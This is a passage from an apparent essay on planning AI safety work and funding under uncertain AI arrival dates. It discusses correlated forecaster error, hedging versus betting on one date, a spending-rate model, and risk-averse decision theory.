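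Evidence from other sources was less dramatic. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, using a metric similar to METR's main one, found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real work than in benchmarks, and that the gap between forecasts and real work is growing. Neither finding refutes METR's, because Anthropic may be moving faster than OpenAI, and skill at real work is different from the speed of research. But a planner can learn more from these findings than from a seventh calculation based on the same report.

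The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the revisions but complained that they came late, since the companies had been describing this pace for months. If so, the forecasters' previous dates were all too late, whereas sceptics now suspect that the new ones are too early. Thezvi also worried that some people were overreacting, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

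### What the record of revisions suggests

Forecasts of AI have mostly moved earlier.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Earlier forecast | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 (April 2026) |
| Lifland | Automated coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 (April 2026) |
| Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2030 | 2027 (November 2026) |
| Hassabis | AGI | 5 to 10 years away (December 2025) | 2028 or 2029 (October 2026) |
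| Surveyed AI researchers | Machines better than people at every task | 2060 (2022 survey) | 2047 (2023 survey) |

In their study of AGI forecasting, the RAND researchers take the matching results from surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as a sign that the shift toward shorter timelines is real. They add that estimates on the forecasting site Metaculus have shortened from 50 years to about five. A survey of AI researchers includes people well outside the circle around METR and AI Futures Project, so its matching result is some evidence for the shift. But the people who answer surveys and trade in markets follow much of the same news. The RAND researchers also say that current forecasting relies on a narrow set of methods, all with significant limitations.

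Some evidence has also supported later forecasts. In an August 2025 post, Greenblatt recalled reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant models with eight-hour horizons by then. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours on METR's tasks, so anyone who had expected eight hours should have made their forecast later. Over the following year or so, progress was mostly faster than expected, and Todd's comparison found that AI experts and superforecasters had both underestimated it.

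Revisions in opposite directions don't show that forecasters used different evidence, which would be reassuring. Two people can see the same METR result and revise in opposite directions if one had expected more and the other less. Their forecasts end up closer together, and both now depend on that result. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland each moved their dates about a year and a half earlier, so the gap of roughly two years between them hardly changed. By November, both expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. This suggests that their errors are highly correlated, and that this group's errors are less correlated with those of the expert panel, which forecast much later dates. The revisions can't be used to calculate *c*, because nobody will know how large the errors are until the milestones arrive.

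Past revisions to timelines are a weak guide to the next surprise. A commenter on Kidd's post suggested that because people's timelines keep getting shorter, planners should consider how much further theirs might shrink. A forecaster who expects to shorten their timeline next year should shorten it now. But someone who did so in early 2025 because timelines had been shrinking would have found GPT-5 disappointing.

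### How shared error affects the objection

The objection favours betting on one date when that date is likely enough, and the usual reason for thinking so is that forecasters agree. Suppose they all give probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to AI arriving in 2027, 2035 and 2045. With the payoffs from the three-date example, the bet on 2027 is worth 7.3 and the robust choice 6. But suppose the planner also suspects that the forecasts all rest on one misleading result, and would return to probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 if it were discounted. The robust choice is then better if the chance that the forecasts rest on such a result is above 36%.

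A planner who mistook 20 copies of one forecast for independent forecasts would probably think a 36% chance of shared error absurdly high. That chance is much easier to believe when the effective number of forecasts is 1.6. But if the robust choice were worth only 4, the planner should give up the bet only if the chance of shared error were above 92%.

Shared error can also strengthen the case for a bet. Suppose the forecasters agree on a 0.3 chance of 2027 and chances of 0.4 and 0.3 for the two later dates, but may all have missed an acceleration that would raise the chance of 2027 to 0.9 and leave 0.05 for each later date. If the planner thinks there is more than about a 43% chance that they missed it, betting on 2027 beats the robust choice. If METR's central estimate is right, forecasters may have been making this kind of mistake in the summer of 2026.

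Correlated errors are a reason to widen the distribution of arrival dates, but the planner needs other evidence to decide whether the extra probability should go to earlier or later dates. The current date provides a little of that evidence. A forecast of 2027 made in November 2026 could be decades too early but only about a year too late. That is a good reason to keep a long tail of later dates, though it doesn't settle whether 2027 itself deserves a probability of 0.4 or 0.8, and the bet depends on that probability.

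For one researcher with constant returns, correlation between forecasts matters only if it changes these probabilities. If the researcher has already allowed for shared error and still gives 2027 a probability of 0.7, the bet is worth 7.3, whether the 0.7 came from one source or 20. But someone who relies on one source should expect larger revisions. A student who chose a four-year project in August because Lifland's median was 2030 would have seen that median move by about three years before the end of the first term. The risk of such revisions favours work that is easy to redirect, if it is otherwise about as good.

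Correlated errors in forecasts matter more to the field than to any one person. If everyone reads the same forecast and plans for the date it favours, the field makes one large bet, although each person thinks they have made only a small one. Independent forecasts would have spread people's work across dates somewhat, because their errors would have differed.

The earlier model of 100 workers with logarithmic returns gives a rough estimate of how much is lost when forecasters share an error. Suppose leverage is the same for every date, the forecasters agree on probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the evidence actually supports 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3.

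| Workers on 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | Expected value if the forecast is sound | Expected value if 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| 70 / 20 / 10 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| 30 / 40 / 30 | 5.0 | 5.1 |

If the forecast is wrong, a field that has everyone prepare for 2027 loses about 60% of what it could have achieved. A field that accepts the same forecast but divides its workers among timelines in proportion to the forecast's probabilities loses about 9%. It also does better than the concentrated field if the forecast is right. People can all believe the same forecast without much harm, as long as they notice where others are working and fill the gaps.

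Thezvi gives similar advice for the period after METR's report: a plan is bad if it assumes that nothing decisive can happen in 2027, or if it assumes that everything decisive will happen then and has no fallback. A field can avoid both mistakes with robust projects or a mixture of specialised ones. The advice therefore supports the objector's right to specialise, but counts against everyone specialising in 2027 timelines.

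A funder who wants to guard against shared error could also pay for evidence from outside the usual sources. The RAND researchers recommend bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology, and having independent groups test influential models. In the formula, lowering the correlation among 20 forecasters from 0.6 to 0.2 raises their effective number from 1.6 to 4.2. Paying for another 80 forecasters who read METR's reports, with the correlation still at 0.6, would raise it only from 1.6 to 1.7.

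## What does it cost to be badly wrong about the date?

When forecasters share an error, a planner who relies on them may have the date badly wrong. Expected value already includes the size of that possible mistake, though many people treat it as a separate reason to hedge. In the three-date example, the bet on 2035 achieves only 1 unit if AI arrives in 2027, whereas the choice specialised for 2027 would have achieved 10. The bet's value of 4.6 includes that poor result, weighted by its 30% probability. A planner who calculates the 4.6 and then marks the bet down because the mistake would be serious has counted the mistake twice.

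A large loss is a further reason to hedge only if the payoff table omits part of it, the planner couldn't undo it later, or the planner is risk-averse.

### Losses that the table may leave out

People who expect AI later than it comes may still be building their safeguards when it arrives. Planners probably fear this loss most, but the table usually includes it already. The 2027 specialist scores 10 because finished safeguards would prevent harm in 2027, so subtracting that same harm from the score for the 2035 bet would count it twice.

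If the planner decides that a catastrophe in 2027 would be worse than they had assumed, they should raise every payoff for that date. Doubling them makes the bet on 2027 worth 6.7 and the robust choice 7.8. Tripling them makes the bet worth 9.7 and the robust choice 9.6. So if the danger is great enough and concentrated on one date, the planner should bet on that date instead of hedging.

Some harm from expecting AI too late does need its own entry. An adviser who assures a government that AI is at least ten years away may persuade it to drop an emergency plan. If AI then arrives in 2027, the adviser has made things worse than doing nothing would have, so the payoff should be negative.

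Expecting AI too early can also do harm. People leave degrees they would have needed, and funders spend in a hurry. In his essay for Forethought, Ord says most people who hear a forecaster name a year will complain once it passes without incident, and may then dismiss the forecaster's whole community. He expects some of this in 2027, because many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction, although its authors meant it to illustrate how AI might arrive early.

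Someone betting on a date could easily miss this loss, since much of it falls on other people. Suppose that, in the field of 100 workers that put 46 on 2027, 31 on 2035 and 23 on 2045, public claims about 2027 make all the work on the two later dates 20% less effective. The field loses about 0.68 units of expected value, as much as if 25 of the 46 people working on 2027 had done no work.

But the damage comes from naming a year in public, not from preparing for it. A team can build monitoring tools for 2027 while telling everyone that AI may not arrive until 2045. Ord's warning is therefore a strong reason to publish a probability distribution over dates, but a fairly weak reason to avoid betting on a particular date. The warning is harder for campaigners to heed, because urgency is often their main argument.

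### Slow projects that might finish too late

Expecting AI too early also leads people to turn down slow projects. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen promotes reprogenetics, which would use genetics and reproductive technology to let parents have, among other things, more intelligent children. He hopes some of those children could solve alignment. He says several funders have told him, roughly, that AGI is coming too soon for this to matter.

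Benson-Tilsen guesses that a coherent version of their view would be something like a 90% chance of AGI within 20 years. A project that produces results only after 20 years would then keep 10% of its value, so it would have to be ten times as good as work that produces results immediately. If the chance were 40%, the project would keep 60% of its value and would have to be about 1.7 times as good. A funder therefore can't dismiss such a project just by saying that AGI will probably come first.

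This is one advocate's account of private conversations, and the funders may have had other doubts. Someone who replied to him asked how he knew that more intelligent people wouldn't simply build AGI faster.

Ord has felt the same pressure. He hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close, and afterwards he believed there was no time for another. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. A new book that needs five years to have an impact would keep 80% of its value on his own forecast, and half on Greenblatt's, which gives a 50% chance of AGI within five years.

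The gap between those forecasters matters less than it sounds, because both forecasts can favor the same project. If the book would do 10 units of good and a quicker project 6, the book is worth 8 on Ord's forecast, so he should write it, but only 5 on Greenblatt's, so he should choose the quicker project. If the book would do 13 units, both should write it.

Ord accepts a one-in-five chance that he would regret his decision. He also points out that people dread spending years on something that AI suddenly makes obsolete, although feeling foolish afterwards doesn't mean the decision was wrong. Failing to write a book that would have been useful is a much harder mistake to notice than publishing one too late, because nobody finds out what the unwritten book would have achieved.

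### Starting early and changing course

A planner who can change course later loses less from a wrong guess, especially if they start with an early date, because, as Delaney argues, there will be time to pivot if AI is late. For the student, starting with the 2027 plan and then switching did better than the robust choice, but that calculation assumed a late start keeps 70% of a specialist's value.

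Suppose a planner starts with the 2027 plan and moves to the 2035 plan if AI hasn't come. Having started late, they achieve only a share *k* of the 10 units that the 2035 specialist would have achieved. They still achieve 1 unit if AI arrives in 2045. The expected value is

$$0.3 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 10k + 0.3 \times 1 = 3.3 + 4k$$

This beats the robust choice's 6 only if *k* is above about 68%. For a planner who can switch again after 2035 and keep the same share of the 2045 specialist's value, the threshold is only 43%.

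| Share of value kept after a late start | Switch once, to the 2035 plan | Switch again if AI hasn't come by 2035 | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.9 | 5.8 | 6 |
| 50% | 5.3 | 6.5 | 6 |
| 70% | 6.1 | 7.9 | 6 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 9.3 | 6 |

The planner could also start with the robust choice and move to the 2035 plan once 2027 has passed. If AI arrives in 2027, this does 4 units less good than starting with the 2027 plan. It is the better start only if it makes the later move much easier, keeping at least 30 percentage points more of the 2035 specialist's value.

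Whether a late start can keep 68% depends on the work. A three-year training course can start in 2028 and still be running well before 2035. Delaney makes an exception for work such as community building, which has to be done year by year and can't be rushed at the end. If a community grows by 20% a year, starting two years late leaves it at 69% of the size it would have reached, just above the 68% needed. At 25% a year, it reaches only 64%, so the robust choice is better. A treaty that needs eight years of negotiation would not be ready in 2035 if work on it started in 2028.

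The example also makes switching look simpler than it is, because its first two dates are eight years apart. Real timelines have no such gap. Suppose that in every year AI hasn't yet arrived, it has a 15% chance of arriving within the next 12 months. If the urgent plan looks best this year, it will look best next year too, for the same reasons. There is a 44% chance that after five years AI still won't have arrived and the planner won't have started the slow work. A planner who intends to switch should probably decide in advance which year to do it, or make sure that somebody else has started the slow work.

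Better evidence may not solve this problem, since Ord expects the uncertainty to last until AI arrives. That is a serious objection to waiting for a clear forecast before acting. It is a weaker objection to preparing for 2027 first, since planners who do that don't need a warning to be ready for early arrival, but they may not know when to stop.

Some plans also produce more evidence than others, as a commenter on Kidd's post noted. Someone who tests new models every month will probably notice a slowdown before someone writing a book. The table gives a rough idea of what noticing early could be worth. If late starts keep 70% of their value, a planner who learns in 2028 whether to prepare for 2035 or 2045 has an expected value of 7.9, compared with 6.1 for one who always moves to the 2035 plan.

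Another of Kidd's commenters borrowed a rule from the mathematics of search, which is to spend about the first 37% of the available time exploring before committing. With a median estimate of 15 years, that allowed five or six years of exploration. But only about three years remained if the commenter counted their time as a software engineer, and less than one if they also counted their degree. The rule also assumes a known end date, which nobody has for AI timelines.

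### A model of when to spend

Funders face the same problem, because they can't spend money they saved for a late date once an early one has passed. In October 2022, Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer published a model from the Center on Long-Term Risk that calculates how fast funders should spend. Many of its inputs are now out of date, but it shows what the best spending rate depends on.

They imagine a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over the people developing AI, and the rest earns a return. Both research and influence lose value over time. The authors guessed that influence would halve in a little under three years, while research would lose only about 3% a year. (They also guessed that between 1% and 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI arrived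 in 2050.)

Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, *S*. The chance that AGI goes well, *Q*, follows an S-shaped curve:

$$Q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-l(S - S_0)}}$$

Here *l* sets how steep the curve is and *S*<sub>0</sub> is the level of preparation that gives an even chance of success. The funder chooses a spending schedule to maximise

$$U = \int_0^\infty Q(t)\,p(t)\,e^{-dt}\,dt$$

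where *p(t)* is the probability density of AGI arriving at time *t*, and *d* allows for other catastrophes that would make the work useless. This is the sum used for expected value throughout the three-date example, with a continuous range of dates instead of three.

The best average rate of spending for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's money each year, came out as follows.

| How hard it is to make AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
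|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | About 25% | About 18% | About 15% |
| Medium | About 30% | About 12% | About 10% |
| Hard | About 35% | About 8% | About 5–6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that the community was spending at most 3% a year. In their model, if the problem was of medium difficulty, the best schedule was 39% better than spending 4% a year forever when the median date for AI was 2030, and 12% better when it was 2050. If the problem was hard, the gains were 12% and less than 2%. So in this model, underspending does more harm when AI is likely to come early. They didn't publish a matching figure for a funder who spends 35% a year and then has to wait until 2050, so the results don't show whether underspending or overspending is worse.

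The S-shaped curve explains why a hard problem calls for the fastest spending on short timelines and the slowest on long ones. Extra preparation does the most good in the steep middle part of the curve. A funder with little time has to spend quickly to reach it, while one with decades can save until they can afford to.

In the model, it rarely makes sense for a funder to spend as if AGI will arrive earlier or later than they expect. If they expect it soon, saving for a late arrival makes sense only under special conditions, such as when success is almost impossible now but achievable after a few decades of preparation. If they expect it late, spending fast makes sense when research can't replace influence, and influence is either short-lived or rapidly becoming more expensive.

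Some runs of the model included a "fire alarm", a period before AGI when the funder knows it is coming and can spend on last-minute work. An alarm that let the funder spend 10% of the money over six months raised the value of the best schedule by 36%. One that allowed 20% over a year raised it by 56%. If Ord is right that the uncertainty won't be resolved in time, funders should not count on these gains.

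Cook later replaced the single guesses with ranges for nearly all the inputs and looked for a spending schedule that did well on average across them. The best constant rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best schedule was about 8% until 2030 and about 6% afterwards. These figures come from a small number of simulations, but they are far below the 25–35% that the model gives for a funder confident of a 2030 median.

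The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes on each, and only five on some. He used a Metaculus median of 2040 for AGI and assumed that the community's money was growing by 20% a year. More than half of that money belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur, whose fortune collapsed the following month. AGI's arrival date is fixed in the model, so the results leave out any benefit from spending that might delay it.

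In a second version, the funder builds up skills, people and trust, then uses them in a final push. That push peaks after the most likely arrival date because the community's capacity is growing faster than the probability of AGI is falling. One commenter in the forum discussion of the Center on Long-Term Risk model found this so counterintuitive that they wondered whether it refuted the model. The result doesn't necessarily refute it, because a distribution with a long tail puts most of its probability after its peak. But a funder who followed the advice would be relying on a guess about growth, and would do too little in the years when AI was most likely to arrive.

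The model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* gives much lower spending rates. Its best rate never exceeds 5% a year, even when AGI is likely to come soon. The author says the model is wrong, though it may still be right in the ways that matter. For a funder with short timelines, the two models' rates differ by a factor of five or more, so neither is a safe guide to how much money to hold back.

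### Aversion to risk

A certain 5 units and an even chance of 10 or nothing have the same expected value. Some philosophers think that a reasonable person may still prefer the certain 5, and Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows this preference.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, explains the theory with the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. She can visit a nature reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected value, 50 against 49, but it seems sensible to choose the first.

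In Buchak's theory, you start from the worst result and add the possible improvement, weighted by a function *R* of the chance of getting it. With only two possible results, the value is

$$REU = u_{\text{worst}} + R(p)\,(u_{\text{best}} - u_{\text{worst}})$$

If *R*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected value. A risk-averse person gives the improvement less weight than its probability. Pettigrew uses *R*(*p*) = *p*<sup>*k*</sup>, where a higher *k* means more caution, and regards *k* = 1.5 as moderate. At that level, a 50% chance of 100 birds is worth about as much as 35 birds for certain.

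For a planner with *k* = 1.5, the bet on 2035 is worth 1 + 9 × 0.4<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 3.3. A robust choice therefore needs to achieve only 3.3 on every date to match it, instead of 4.6. The equal split achieves 4 on every date, so this planner prefers it to any bet. Like minimax regret, this kind of risk aversion can justify a split even when returns are constant.

### Risk to the world or to one's own results

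That calculation assumes that the planner dislikes risk in how much good they do themselves. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) argues that this attitude conflicts with benevolence, the wish for the world to be better, whoever improves it. In one of its examples, Jon is about to help after a landslide. He hopes it is severe because he would then save six people instead of two, even though 14 others would die instead of one.

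They also show that avoiding risk in one's own results can be self-defeating when many people do it. Suppose 1,000 donors each choose to do 4 units of good for certain over an independent 50% chance of doing 10. Together they do 4,000 units. If they had all taken the gamble, they would almost certainly have done more than 4,500.

Bets on the date of AI aren't independent, because everyone who backs 2035 is right or wrong together. But the field can still remove the risk without each person hedging. Three funders who each back a different date together do 12 units of good whenever AI arrives, the same as if each had split their money equally. A funder who cares about the total, and knows that others have covered 2027 and 2035, can back 2045 without adding to anyone's risk.

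Caring about risk to the world can also lead to a different choice. Suppose the world will be far worse off if AI arrives in 2027 than in 2035, and best off if it arrives in 2045, and that the funder's help is too small to change that order. A risk-averse funder then gives help in 2027 more weight than that date's 30% probability, because it is the worst case. With *k* = 1.5, the weights for 2027, 2035 and 2045 are about 0.41, 0.42 and 0.16. With *k* = 2.5, they are about 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05.

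| Choice | Expected value | Averse to risk in own results, k = 1.5 | Averse to risk for the world, k = 1.5 | Averse to risk for the world, k = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised for 2027 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Specialised for 2035 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Specialised for 2045 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Equal split among the three | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Timeline-robust | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

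For someone averse to risk in the state of the world, the split is again no better than its best part. A very cautious planner, with *k* above about 2.3, should bet everything on 2027. Protecting against the worst case is a concentrated bet if only one kind of work protects against it. So a planner who justifies a timeline-robust choice by caution also has to say what they are cautious about.

### Should people acting for others be cautious?

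Many writers on charity think that people trying to do good for others shouldn't be risk-averse at all. Tomasik (2013) traces risk aversion in charity to personal finance, where caution makes sense because meeting your basic needs matters more than a long shot at a second mansion. People carry the same caution over to charity, even though helping twice as many people is about twice as good. He makes an exception for small start-up charities, where diminishing returns and the chance to learn from several projects favour diversifying. Much AI safety work is of that kind, but those reasons for diversifying don't depend on being risk-averse.

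In *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences a good reason...*, Snowden (2015) argues against risk-averse giving in direct response to Buchak. He grants that her work has raised new doubts about whether rationality forbids risk aversion, but thinks risk aversion is still unjustified for someone with altruistic aims.

Buchak draws nearly the opposite conclusion. She proposes that when you choose for someone whose attitude to risk you don't know, you should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Pettigrew supports part of this with a story about eight roped climbers. The leader must decide, without consulting the others, whether to go on to the summit and risk a fall that would badly injure everyone. Five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because the cautious ones deserve extra weight when a choice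 could seriously harm people.

But he thinks Buchak's full principle is too strong. It would forbid a risk even if the chance that the person would object were only one in a million. It would also seem to stop a government from building nuclear power stations that most people want if a few reasonable citizens thought them too dangerous.

The climbers are a better comparison for AI than a donation to an ordinary charity, because a bad outcome would harm people who never agreed to the risk. But the leader can keep everyone safe by turning back, and a safety funder has no such option. AI may arrive in 2027 whatever they fund, and even the robust choice leaves some danger.

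Pettigrew also shows that risk aversion can lead to extreme conclusions. He compares donating to a fund that makes human extinction less likely with donating to one that makes it more likely. In his model, a very long and happy future has a probability of one in 100,000, and an equally long but miserable one has a probability of one in ten million. The happy future is as good as the miserable one is bad, so expected value strongly favours preventing extinction.

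Moderate risk aversion reverses this. With *k* = 1.5, the weight on the happy future falls to about 3 in 100 million, while the weight on the miserable one rises to about 15 in 100 million. Preventing extinction makes both futures slightly more likely, and the risk-averse planner minds the extra misery more than they value the extra happiness. By this reasoning, they should pay to hasten extinction. Pettigrew says many people will think this refutes the moral assumptions behind the model, but he doesn't take a side.

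*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a 2024 reply in the philosophy journal *The Monist*, makes several objections. One is that our choices affect which people will exist and how they will feel about risk, so there is no fixed group of future people whose caution we could respect. Another is that even a very risk-averse person needn't want extinction, because reducing the dangers future people will face might be better. By that reasoning, a cautious AI safety funder would support work on whichever arrival date has the worst likely outcome, even if another date is more probable.
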